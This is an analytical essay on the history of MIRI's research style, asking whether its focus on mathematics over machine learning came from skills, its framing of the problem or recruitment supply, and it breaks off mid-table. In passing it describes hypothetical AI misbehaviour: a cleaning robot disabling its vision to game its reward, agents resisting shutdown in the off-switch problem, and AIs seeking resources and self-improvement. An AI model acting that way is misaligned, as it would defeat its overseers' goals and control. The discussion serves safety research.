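A taste for logic could have produced both the argument and the hiring, with the argument justifying what people already wanted to do. One critic suspected something similar, writing that MIRI took little interest in people who were good at practical AI, and that this might explain why it spent so much time on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. A defender of MIRI replied that its staff used "mathematics" to mean precision in general, and that formal statements of the problem would make it easier to interest the wider AI community. The defender had a background in philosophy, so he was at least not recommending his own training.

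The dates are a better test. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length report from 2001, Yudkowsky described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need, and how its psychology would differ from a human's. The abstract does not mention new mathematics. By 2005, he was hoping for provably correct rewrites of an AI's own code, though MIRI's published hiring plans still called for programmers. MIRI did not have a team of mathematicians who could have persuaded him to take this approach until years later.

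He also felt underqualified in the subject he was moving towards. If he had chosen a research plan to fit his existing skills, he would more likely have stayed with cognitive architecture and programming, or with the essays on reasoning for which he was best known. He therefore seems to have concluded that the problem called for mathematics, whether or not he was right.

Yudkowsky's background is harder to rule out as an influence on the idea of designing a safe mind from scratch, because the idea was already there in 2001. He had no recorded training in ML and distrusted academic AI. Someone who had spent years improving other people's learning systems might naturally have asked how to make those systems safer, but someone without that experience had less reason to start there. His background came before his view of the problem, and it may have made the most important step in the argument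 seem obvious before he had worked out his reasons for it. Steinhardt and Amodei, who had more experience with learning systems, both doubted that step.

The last step of the argument, from needing new mathematics to hiring mathematicians, is also weaker than MIRI's hiring implied. Soares expected that knowledge of practical AI would one day be crucial, and the eight months Rahtz spent suggest that people acquire it slowly. An institute planning decades ahead could have hired one ML practitioner early. Muehlhauser also favoured technical work for other reasons, such as its better reception among academics, but in 2013 those reasons would have supported work on ML at least as well as work on logic.

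### The bet against deep learning

In an online discussion in the early 2020s, a critic said that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and had lost just as heavily. A member of MIRI's side agreed that this was true in two ways. First, Yudkowsky had not predicted, before deep learning took off, that neural networks would be a big deal. He had expected some approach other than neural networks or the old hand-written logic to master Go, for example. Second, MIRI had concluded that nobody could make deep learning systems reliably safe, so it tried to find a kind of AI that people could. It expected to fail, but thought the attempt worth making because so much was at stake.

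The forecast about Go was wrong, but the judgement about safety is still in dispute. MIRI's defender said the institute was as pessimistic about deep learning as ever. The critic partly agreed that current methods offered no strong assurance of safety, but thought a weaker assurance might be enough. Researchers might, for instance, copy whatever in the brain makes people care about each other and test the results in simulated worlds. The defender doubted that anyone would have time to do this before less careful developers built something dangerous.

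The two bets are easy to confuse because for years they favoured the same recruits. Someone who expected neural networks to fail had no reason to hire people who trained them, and neither did someone who expected them to succeed but thought the result would be impossible to make safe. Muehlhauser's remark about the "massive kluge" shows that by October 2013 MIRI's director, at least, did not need the mistaken forecast that neural networks would fail to justify looking for mathematicians. For the earlier years, when Yudkowsky was forming his view of what a safe AI would look like, it is hard to tell how much of that view came from the argument about safety and how much from his low expectations of neural networks.

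## The case that machine learning researchers could not be recruited

MIRI's beliefs gave it little reason to look for ML practitioners, but perhaps it could not have hired them anyway. Very few people knew deep learning, and the largest technology companies were competing to employ them. Most of them had probably never heard of any effort to reduce the risk from superintelligence. The people who did worry about the risk were far more likely to write ordinary software. In the strongest version of this explanation, a taste for logic and a theory of safe AI made little difference, and an institute that wanted only neural network experiments in 2013 would still have hired mathematicians and programmers, because they were the people who answered.

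### The readers of LessWrong

LessWrong's readership is the closest thing to a list of people MIRI could easily reach. *2014 Survey Results* gives the professions of the 1,503 readers who answered that year's questionnaire, up from about 1,200 in 2012.

| Profession | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 39 (3.3%) | 42 (2.8%) |
| Other academic computing | 72 (6.1%) | 106 (7.1%) |
| Practical computing | 344 (29%) | 477 (31.7%) |
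| Mathematics | 109 (9.2%) | 121 (8.1%) |
| Physics | 66 (5.6%) | 65 (4.3%) |
| Philosophy | 36 (3%) | 36 (2.4%) |

In the two years after AlexNet, the AI group grew by three people. Most readers were also early in their careers. Their average age in 2014 was just under 28, more than a third were students, and 7 per cent had a doctorate. If the rate was the same among readers in AI, three of them had doctorates. The real number was probably higher, since AI is a research field, but still small.

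### Ten hires drawn at random

If MIRI had picked ten researchers at random from the 2014 respondents, each would have had a 0.972 chance of being from outside AI, and the chance that all ten were would have been 0.972¹⁰, or about 75 per cent. For a team of three, the number of researchers MIRI had at the start of 2015, the chance would have been 92 per cent. The lack of ML people on that team is therefore almost no evidence that MIRI was avoiding them.

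The same draw would rarely produce a majority of mathematicians. The probability of exactly k mathematicians among the ten is C(10, k) × 0.081ᵏ × 0.919¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from ten. Summing this from k = 6 to 10 gives about 0.00004, or fewer than one draw in 10,000. A typical draw would contain three working programmers and perhaps one mathematician. So the readership can explain why ML people were missing, but not why most of the ten were mathematicians.

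MIRI's real team was less lopsided than the example. Four of its seven researchers at the end of 2016 had their highest degree in mathematics, and a random draw of seven would include at least four mathematicians about once in 800 tries. But the survey asked for profession, not degree. LaVictoire had worked in data science and Critch in stock trading, so both might have chosen other answers. If only Fallenstein and Garrabrant count as mathematicians, chance could almost explain MIRI's surplus, since about one random draw in ten would include at least two.

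Once MIRI began to grow, it also found more people with some ML background than would be expected by chance. LaVictoire had worked in ML and Taylor had studied it. If both would have given AI as their profession, they were two of the seven, and a random draw would include that many less than 2 per cent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that MIRI turned such people away.

These probabilities deserve little weight. Respondents chose whether to take the surveys, and some of the people MIRI hired may never have filled one in. The AI category was wider than ML and could include someone who worked on logic or planning, while an engineer who trained models for a company might have ticked "practical computing". Most importantly, MIRI got to know people at workshops and chose carefully rather than hiring at random, so the number of candidates mattered more than their share of the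 readership. The forty-two people in AI were six times as many as MIRI had on its research team, and hiring one or two of them would have changed the team's mix of skills considerably.

A slightly more realistic model assumes that MIRI considered only readers in mathematics or AI and had no preference between the two fields. Mathematicians made up 121 of those 163 readers, or 74 per cent, so ten hires would include seven or eight of them on average. MIRI could easily have hired mostly mathematicians this way, but the chance of hiring nobody from AI would have been only about 5 per cent. The model also assumes that MIRI had already ruled out the third of its readers who wrote software for a living. MIRI had stopped looking mainly for programmers because it had changed its mind about the problem, not because they were scarce among its readers.

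### Fifty experts

Outside the readership, deep learning experts were extremely scarce. In January 2014 Yoshua Bengio, a founder of the field, estimated that there were about 50 worldwide, many of them still graduate students. About a dozen worked at DeepMind, and Bengio thought this was the main reason Google had just bought the company, reportedly for more than $400 million. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), which reports these estimates, also quotes the head of Microsoft Research comparing the experts' seven-figure pay to that of new quarterbacks. MIRI and FHI together spent $1.75 million that year, so one such salary would have taken more than half of their combined spending.

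The companies could also offer researchers the chance to work at a scale MIRI could hardly match. Google's Peter Norvig recalled asking Geoffrey Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

Pay remained very high as the field grew. *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*, a New York Times report carried in Gulf News, puts DeepMind's staff costs in 2016 at $345,000 per employee. By 2017 a typical specialist, even one who had just finished a doctorate, could get $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares. Non-profits had to compete with these salaries. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* reports that OpenAI paid one researcher more than $1.9 million in 2016 and spent over $7 million of its first-year budget of $11 million on salaries and benefits. OpenAI's spending on staff was more than AI Impacts' rough estimate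 of what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2016, although most of OpenAI's staff did other work.

These figures are strong evidence that MIRI could not have outbid Google for one of Bengio's fifty, but it did not need one of them. Someone with an ordinary ML doctorate could have run useful experiments and told colleagues which of their assumptions about learning systems were wrong, and there were many more people like that. NIPS, a leading ML conference, had slightly fewer than 2,000 participants in 2013 and more than 7,500 in 2017, according to ITPro Today's *Demand for AI Talent Turns Once-Staid Conference Into Draft Day*. Machine Learning Times gives 3,800 for 2015, and RBC Borealis' *NIPS 2016* gives more than 5,000 for 2016. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* finds that attendance at six of the largest AI conferences rose by an average of 21 per cent a year between 2011 and 2018.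 Conference crowds include recruiters and curious outsiders, so attendance is only a rough guide to the number of people who could do the work.

Estimates of the number of AI researchers depend on who counts as qualified. Element AI, a Montreal company, estimated in 2017 that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could do serious AI research. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) reported other estimates above 300,000. Even the low figure is hundreds of times the size of the AI risk community's research staff.

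The reason researchers were hard to recruit also changed over the period. In 2012 few people knew deep learning, but companies had only begun to compete for them, and a new graduate might have been affordable. By 2016 many more people had the right skills, but hiring them cost far more. Early 2014 may have been the worst time to recruit, because experts were still scarce and companies were already competing to hire them.

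Some machine learning researchers turned down higher pay. Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal, saying he didn't think ten times the pay would make him happier. Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington rejected an offer from a Google-run laboratory that would have more than tripled his salary of about $180,000, and chose a post at the non-profit Allen Institute, where he could continue teaching. MIRI had hired Soares from Google. An organisation that believed the future of humanity was at stake might have found one or two ML researchers who would also accept lower pay.

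MIRI could also have trained its own machine learning researchers. The New York Times reported that small companies unable to match the big salaries were hiring physicists and astronomers for their mathematics, and that Google and Facebook ran deep learning classes for engineers they already employed. MIRI had access to plenty of people with similar backgrounds. Training would have been harder in 2013, when there were fewer courses, and according to the same report, real expertise takes an intuitive skill that some people call "a dark art". Still, what these employers did suggests that an organisation could partly solve a shortage of machine learning experts if it wanted to.

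### What ML researchers told Kaufman

Machine learning researchers' willingness to be recruited is harder to measure than pay. The best evidence is informal and comes from Jeff Kaufman, who spent most of July 2017 asking people about the risk from superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), he thanks fifteen people by name and several who wished to remain anonymous. The fifteen include Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University, and people already working on AI safety, such as Amodei and Christiano.

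By then *Superintelligence* had been out for three years and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for one, yet many of the ML researchers he spoke to still knew nothing of the field. Presumably even fewer knew of it in 2013. This partly supports the recruitment explanation, because people do not apply for jobs in a field they have never heard of. But they had not refused to join it either. MIRI's 2012 recruiting plans included no activities at ML conferences, and it is hard to know what a few years of talks there would have achieved.

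Machine learning researchers who knew of MIRI's theoretical work were generally negative about it, because they did not think such theory could progress without being grounded in real systems. Littman worried that the AI risk community was drawing conclusions that were consistent with one another but untested against the world. He argued that the work was probably not making progress if nobody could tell whether it was.

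In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), Kaufman sorted the views he had heard into three camps. He thought most ML researchers considered human-level AI too far off for anyone to do useful safety work yet. Others wanted to make current systems more transparent and robust, either because advanced AI might resemble them or because the lessons would carry over. The third camp, which he associated mainly with MIRI, wanted a theoretical foundation first. He thought ML people doubted this approach mainly because they believed researchers have to keep testing ideas in real systems. The theorists doubted that anyone could trust a system on observational evidence alone.

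An ML researcher in the first camp would probably have turned down any safety job, while one in the second might have refused to work on agent foundations but happily accepted a post studying how learned systems go wrong. The supply of willing ML researchers therefore depended partly on the job. Hardly anyone offered posts of the latter kind before 2016, so MIRI's shortage may have been much worse than that of the field as a whole.

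Kaufman also suspected that publicity had made recruiting harder. His *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) draws on Open Philanthropy's notes on the early history of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. As he read them, when enthusiasts heavily promote a new field before it has any scientific success, scientists in neighbouring fields turn against it. The new field then lacks people who could do serious technical work and makes little progress, and scientists may start to avoid nearby subjects as well. He thought the study of AI risk was close to provoking the same reaction but might still avoid it.

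MIRI's history fits the pattern fairly well, since the essays, the conference and the Harry Potter novel came before most of its technical results. If Kaufman was right, the way the community had presented itself caused some of the shortage. But his evidence is thin. He had spoken to a few people, found partly through his own contacts, and said he lacked the ML knowledge to judge the technical dispute. Elon Musk's recent remarks about AI, which MIRI did not control, had also annoyed researchers.

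### A readership gathered by essays

The LessWrong readership was largely a product of MIRI's own writing, which weakens the recruitment explanation's assumption that MIRI had to accept the supply of people it had. In the 2014 survey, 28.4 per cent of respondents had read all or almost all of Yudkowsky's main series of essays, and another 16 per cent had read about three quarters. A quarter had found the site through the Harry Potter novel, and 14 per cent had been reading since Overcoming Bias, the blog that preceded it. The five blogs and websites that had sent the most readers included a blog about atheism but none devoted to ML.

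*2014 Survey Results* notes that the same readers also tended to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, expect cryonics to work and approve of MIRI's mission. When MIRI recruited from this group, it was choosing among people already drawn to its founder's way of thinking, so its framing had influenced who was available to recruit.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a similar process in the later and much larger field. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community, held together because recruitment and research reinforce each other. Online forums and career advice bring in newcomers, who then read and write the research that appears on the forums.

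In Overthink's *Episode 101*, a podcast interview, Ahmed says that recruits came mostly from a few subjects, including computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They started with blogs and then read a common set of books, including *Superintelligence*. Members posted much of their research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. Ahmed had met such people for years as a graduate student at Berkeley, but always at the edges of academic conversations.

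The research by Ahmed's group is useful evidence of how a close network can choose its own members, but not of what happened in 2013. It began in 2022, when the field had far more money, and Ahmed openly criticizes the community's beliefs. The later recruits also included many people who went on to build language models, so a network of blogs and books could bring in ML practitioners once there were suitable jobs for them.

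Yudkowsky's essays did not obviously repel people who worked in AI, either. AI was a small profession, and its members were overrepresented among LessWrong's readers. One respondent in 36 to the LessWrong survey worked in AI, while people who could build ML systems made up only about one in 25,000 of the world's population, even if there were 300,000 of them. The survey's category is broader, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

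MIRI also knew at least one person with ML expertise, Steinhardt, who did not admire its work but took AI risk seriously enough to debate strategy with its leaders in October 2013.

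## What researchers with other training chose to work on

Steinhardt did not go to work for MIRI. Several other people shared MIRI's worry but not its researchers' training, and the three explanations predict different things about what such people would do.

| If research style depends on | An ML practitioner worried about AI risk | A theorist who comes to expect danger from deep learning | The field, once it can hire ML people |
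|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Runs experiments, even if MIRI's argument seems right | Goes on doing theory | Newcomers run experiments, older researchers carry on |
| Framing | Does theory if MIRI's argument seems right, experiments if not | Changes method and learns whatever it requires | Changes only if newcomers or funders reject MIRI's argument |
| Supply | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Changes soon afterwards |

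When an ML practitioner doubts MIRI's argument and runs experiments, the skills and framing explanations account for that choice equally well. It then helps to know whether the doubts or the ML experience came first.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016 six researchers published a list of safety problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today". Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came from several institutions. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

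- It knocks over a vase because going round would take longer (negative side effects).
- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision (reward hacking).
- It should keep a stray phone and throw away a sweet wrapper, but can ask people only occasionally whether they have lost anything (scalable oversight).
- While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
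- It learned to clean on factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office (distributional shift).

Parts of the paper resemble MIRI's work in style. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise a robot by d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between a room's present state and its initial state. But the robot would then also try to stop everybody else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That comparison also has a problem when the robot is carrying a heavy box, since suddenly doing nothing could mean dropping it.

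Another idea is to limit the robot's empowerment, a measure of influence from information theory that is roughly how precisely an agent can control what happens next. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for just one bit, because the only choices are to press it or leave it alone. A robot designed to reduce its influence might also smash the vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

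A person could think of these objections without ever having trained a network. Where little earlier research existed, Amodei and colleagues were mainly trying to define the problem, as MIRI was with its own problems. They differed from MIRI in what they wanted people to do next. For distributional shift, they suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing it on noisy or accented speech. Recognisers of the time did badly on such tests and were usually overconfident. The challenge was to build one that could indicate when its output was uncertain, without making it worse at ordinary speech.

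Some of the six had seen this overconfidence while training speech systems, so their experience suggested problems to them as well as equipping them to work on those problems. A logician at MIRI would probably not have started work on AI safety with speech recognition.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and that bringing it in often led to imprecise speculation. The paper described MIRI as having studied a few of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" and predicted that experiments on current systems would be useful against both near and distant risks. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper, Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

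### Doubts that came before the experience

Amodei's career is the hardest of the six to explain by skills. He was still in biophysics in October 2013, when he questioned whether safety had to be built in from the ground up. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he says that nobody can fully understand the inner workings of a perceptual system, but he is sceptical that an AI containing one would necessarily be dangerous, since the AI might well understand the module's limitations itself. He clearly knew something about such systems already, but he held this opinion before he took a job in ML, so it cannot have come from the job.

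By July 2017 Dario Amodei was at OpenAI and had a fuller account of what safety researchers should do. In Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he divides intelligence into predicting, acting and having goals. He says researchers had mostly worked on the first two, because in a game like Go the goal is easy to specify. If work on prediction and action got far ahead of work on goals, he thought, people might build a very capable AI while they were still beginners at giving it complicated goals. He wanted safety work to be valuable as ordinary ML, even to someone with no interest in the long term, because that would provide an "empirical feedback loop".

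Amodei also told Kaufman that ML had many more promising directions than researchers, so what got explored depended heavily on researchers' interests. This is close to the skills explanation, applied to his own field. Taste probably affects the choice of problem among ML researchers as well as mathematicians.

The order is less clear with Steinhardt. In MIRI's notes from January 2014, he says he would explain the need for safety by pointing to the harm that badly engineered systems cause and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, replied that he had once written a similar draft, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people were not excited by the approach. So he had considered a framing like that of *Concrete Problems* more than two years before the paper appeared.

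Yet the research Steinhardt recommended in that conversation was mostly formal. One reason may be that an ML practitioner at MIRI in 2013 would have had much weaker agents to experiment on than researchers had in 2016. By then reinforcement learning had improved a good deal, and researchers were putting agents into more complicated environments. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the problems they describe had received little attention because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward in a dangerous way.

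Steinhardt stayed with this kind of research. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which he wrote with Hendrycks, Carlini and Schulman, proposed four more problems for ML researchers, including how to make systems withstand hazards and how to monitor them. But he did not think experiments alone were enough. Replying to a reader of his essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he guessed that ML people by default relied 95 per cent on empiricism and 5 per cent on philosophy when making predictions. He preferred a split closer to half and half.

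### What the Berkeley centre told people to read

Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley took theory seriously and still expected newcomers to know ML. Its *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* gives each item a priority from 1 to 5, with 1 the highest. Andrew Ng's ML lecture notes, the first item under "Theoretical Background", have priority 1, as do the AlexNet paper, a deep learning textbook and the standard introduction to reinforcement learning. A textbook on mathematical logic has priority 2. By contrast, Soares's 2014 guide for MIRI did not include ML.

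The Berkeley list also gives priority 1 to *Superintelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky and the short version of MIRI's "Logical Induction", and priority 2 to MIRI's agent foundations agenda. The stated reason for including such work is that theory could make researchers less dependent on trial and error, which matters if testing an AI is difficult or dangerous. This is a milder form of MIRI's argument against relying on tests. The centre said it included current methods because nobody knew what future AI would look like, and existing systems had already produced surprises that should inform people's guesses.

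Believing that theory was valuable did not commit anyone to hiring people without machine learning training. To justify hiring them, MIRI also had to believe that current methods would have little to do with a safe design, or at least that it was too early to study those methods.

Russell's group also wrote theory. One paper on the list, "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), is by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, whose field was AI and robotics. It addresses the problem Yudkowsky had put to Steinhardt in 2013, how to build an agent that has a reason to resist shutdown but leaves the button alone. Suppose a robot is unsure of U, the value of its plan to its owner. If it acts at once, it can expect E[U], the average over the possibilities. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits and lets the owner stop it whenever U is negative, it can expect E[max(U, 0)], which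 is at least as much as either alternative.

For example, if U is equally likely to be 10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, unless it becomes certain of U or the owner is a poor judge. The argument is mathematical and involves no experiment. The group did not choose this approach for lack of other skills, since Abbeel was one of the best-known researchers in robot learning.

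Olah did something similar on a smaller scale. The year *Concrete Problems* came out, he and MIRI's Jessica Taylor wrote a blog post proposing an objective that would make an agent ignore some of the effects of its actions. The post was theoretical work on AI systems that do not resist correction, although Olah had called for grounding the subject in real ML research.

### Two early theorists who knew about learning

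Steve Omohundro had published research on neural networks and learning algorithms well before "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued informally in that paper that a sufficiently advanced AI with almost any goal would try to acquire resources and improve itself, since both would help it reach the goal. He had the background to run experiments, but no AI in 2008 was remotely capable of the behaviour that worried him.

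Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had earlier worked with Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence. They scored an agent π by how well it would do, on average, in every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. Legg is a weaker example than Omohundro, since he came from the theory of learning. He evidently thought an interest in definitions was compatible with building things, because two or three years later he was running a company that trained neural networks.

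These two cases are evidence against the strongest form of the skills explanation, which holds that people who understand learning systems are bound to experiment on them. They are weaker evidence for the framing explanation, because in 2008 anyone who wanted to write about very advanced AI had to do it without examples.

### Theorists who took up deep learning

Jan Leike wrote his doctoral thesis at the Australian National University on the same kind of idealised agents. In 2015 he and Hutter showed that an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's scale depends strongly on an arbitrary choice in the definition, roughly the programming language used to measure a program's length. The following year he published a paper with Taylor and Fallenstein about agents that model one another without infinite regress. This research would have suited him to work at MIRI.

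Christiano's early papers were even closer to MIRI. He co-wrote the FairBot paper and worked with Fallenstein and Taylor on another way for agents to reason about each other. In October 2013, Muehlhauser said that Christiano was developing a result from MIRI's first logic workshop and had just given a talk on it at Harvard.

In 2017 Leike, Christiano, Legg and Amodei were among the six authors of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". Three of the four had made their names in this field with mathematics, and this was an experimental paper. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent at work and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers. If the network gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it puts the probability that a person will prefer the first at

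e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

The agent then trains on the predicted rewards, and people need to judge only the pairs for which the predictions are most uncertain. Rahtz later reproduced this method.

Christiano seems to have changed his view of the problem before he changed his methods. In 2014 he proposed an AI that would estimate how highly a person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and then take the action with the highest rating. The proposal was theoretical, but it suited a machine that learns to predict human judgements, and the 2017 experiments used a crude version of it. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes that Christiano came to think people might build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano called this "prosaic AGI" and criticised both those who thought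 it was too early to do useful safety work on it and those who thought it was probably impossible to make safe.

According to the skills explanation, a theorist would keep doing theory. Christiano was publishing with MIRI's logicians in 2015, but two years later he was training neural networks. He had help from OpenAI, which provided computers and colleagues who could tell when a training run had gone wrong. MIRI could not have given him either.

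Ngo thinks the new surroundings then changed the research. Christiano's later proposals relied on combining many copies of an AI that imitates people, on the theory that imitation is fairly safe. According to Ngo, this theory soon had little connection to the engineering that Christiano and others at OpenAI were doing. They used human feedback to make language models perform better, which led to InstructGPT and eventually contributed to ChatGPT. Ngo thinks a far-sighted company would have done most of the work in those papers purely to improve its products. He is a severe critic and was not yet at OpenAI for most of this, but if he is right, beliefs can lead people to a workplace that then determines much of what they do.

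Ngo moved the other way, from ML engineering to theory. He dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, while working as a research engineer, a doctoral student in philosophy, a forecaster and a specialist in AI governance. He took it up about two years before he wrote his account, although he did not have a strong background in mathematics, and now hopes to use it to make neural networks safe. As the framing explanation predicts, he turned to theory because he became convinced that the problem required it.

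Owain Evans went on to study large language models, including out-of-context reasoning, which is a model's use of facts from its training that are not in the prompt. For example, a model might be trained on text saying that a certain chatbot always answers in German, and then answer in German when told only that it is that chatbot. The idea began as a worry about whether an AI could work out its own situation, and Evans found a way to test it. His case is less useful for choosing between explanations, because he had already trained in both philosophy and ML.

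### How long retraining takes

In November 2018 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published advice from two people who had recently become ML engineers, Catherine Olsson at Google Brain and Daniel Ziegler at OpenAI. Ziegler had left a doctorate in ML at Stanford and then prepared for about six weeks before OpenAI hired him. Neither thought such a job required a PhD.

Six weeks of full-time study is perhaps 250 hours, about half of what Soares spent on his textbooks. A good programmer in 2018 may therefore have needed less new study to get into ML engineering than Soares needed to get into agent foundations, though the comparison makes ML look easier to enter than it was. Ziegler had already studied the subject, was a strong programmer, and joined a team that could teach him the rest.

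Rahtz's eight months of spare time is a better guide for somebody working alone. Amodei went from biophysics to Baidu's AI laboratory in less than a year and a half. These cases suggest that a programmer or mathematician at MIRI could have become a competent ML practitioner in about a year, or perhaps two in 2013, when there were fewer courses and worse software. That is a long time for an institute with three researchers, but it is much shorter than the period in which MIRI did almost no experiments.

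A lack of skills therefore limited what these researchers could work on only for the first year or so. Learning to choose experiments that bear on much more capable AI probably takes longer. *Concrete Problems* had six authors with a good deal of experience between them, and its proposals for avoiding side effects were still tentative.

### Six hundred researchers

A 2025 online count put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 600, with another 500 people in governance and other non-technical work. The largest technical categories were the safety of language models, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network) and a miscellaneous group that was also mostly empirical. The count's creator made an informed guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Readers noticed that one organisation appeared twice and that the figure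 for Google DeepMind looked too low, but errors of that size would not change the overall finding that the field is mostly experimental.

If there were 30 such researchers in 2015, the highest number one participant remembers, the field grew by about 35 per cent a year, so almost everyone in it in 2025 must have arrived after 2015. The change in research style therefore reflects who joined much more than how many theorists changed their minds. Christiano and Leike were influential, but there cannot have been many like them, because there were so few theorists to begin with.

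The work changed once ML people were available, roughly as the supply explanation predicted. They became available partly because companies created safety jobs that suited them and language models gave them something to study. Money mattered too. By Ngo's figures, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. Daniel Dewey, who had earlier worked on AI risk at Oxford, explained that agent foundations had not gained much support among AI researchers, so funding it would do little to attract new people. A funder that wants to recruit ML researchers will naturally fund research they respect, whatever its own opinion of theory.

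Some evidence suggests that training still affects which methods researchers value. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human participants, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. Technical researchers tended to value it less than the others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to unfamiliarity with the methods and to different ideas of what counts as evidence, but the main obstacles respondents reported were practical, such as a lack of time, money or participants. The survey did not cover proofs, and most respondents came from a single conference. Still, if unfamiliarity leads ML researchers to undervalue interviews, it probably also affected how the mathematicians of 2014 judged experiments.

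### Did the field conform too far?

Ngo thinks that the field gave up too much to recruit ML researchers. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 24 February 2026) argues that ML researchers and safety researchers had different basic concepts. For instance, the idea of giving an AI an instruction in English did not fit how many ML researchers of the 2010s thought, because they expected a designer to set its goals through a reward function. Safety researchers spent years translating their ideas into terms that ML researchers would accept, and Ngo believes that this made some of the ideas worse.

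His main example is the term "goal misgeneralisation", which describes an AI learning a goal that fits its training but leads to the wrong behaviour elsewhere. The term implies that there is a correct way to generalise from the training data, and Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that nobody has properly defined it. He admits that ML researchers made safety researchers more precise, and he is less sure that translation did harm in Evans's case, since it led to interesting experiments. Overall, he would still tell his younger self to pay less attention to how ML people thought.

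If this is right, the supply of researchers also influenced how the field framed its problem. The field would have begun describing the problem in ML terms because it wanted ML researchers, and then concluded that the problem required ML. Critics suspected the same circularity at MIRI, with logicians rather than experimenters. The success of experimental work in attracting people would then be poor evidence that MIRI's approach was mistaken.

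Later in 2026 Ngo made a broader case in *What just happened?*, a series of posts that praised the early community for its clear thinking and criticised what came afterwards. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had written about decision theory on LessWrong since its early years, replied to the opening post that the early thinking had not been so clear. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai considered this a huge strategic error and did not think pressure from ML had caused it. He thought that people in general, including those at MIRI, were bad at strategy and philosophy, and that MIRI would have used more money in 2016 to try to carry out the plan.

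Ngo asked how Dai knew that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's statements from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction that he could remember or find, and something Taylor had told him after 2016 about recruitment for a serious push towards advanced AI. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Ngo also answered that the plan's first step was to solve agent foundations, and that a team that got stuck there would have done little damage.

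According to both men, MIRI's researchers did mathematics as a step in a plan. At least one early contributor did it because he enjoyed it. The FairBot paper cites him for its main result, and he worked at Google while he was a MIRI research associate. He had joined hoping to do the mathematics of decision theory, found less of it than he wanted, and left later that year. In the same discussion he wrote that agent foundations has little to do with making today's AI systems safe. He called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and said he just loved doing it.

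## MIRI's attempts to add machine learning, 2016 to 2018

Between 2016 and 2018 MIRI twice tried to bring in new skills while keeping most of its convictions about AI. These attempts are the closest thing to a test of why its research was theoretical. If the cause was a lack of ML skills, the research should have become more experimental once people with those skills had time and authority. But if MIRI's view of the problem was the cause, the newcomers should have ended up doing work that resembled MIRI's existing research.

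### Eight problems for learned systems

In May 2016, MIRI announced a second research programme (MIRI, 2016). Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, half the research team, would spend most of their time on it for at least a year, while the others continued working on agent foundations. They took progress in deep learning as a sign that fairly simple methods could be very powerful and general, and wanted to know what would follow if such methods led to human-level AI.

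The full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), came out in July and listed eight problems in alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its operators intend.

| Problem | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | The training examples don't settle how to classify a new case, and the system guesses |
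| Robust human imitation | A system trained to answer like a person learns the grammar and not the content |
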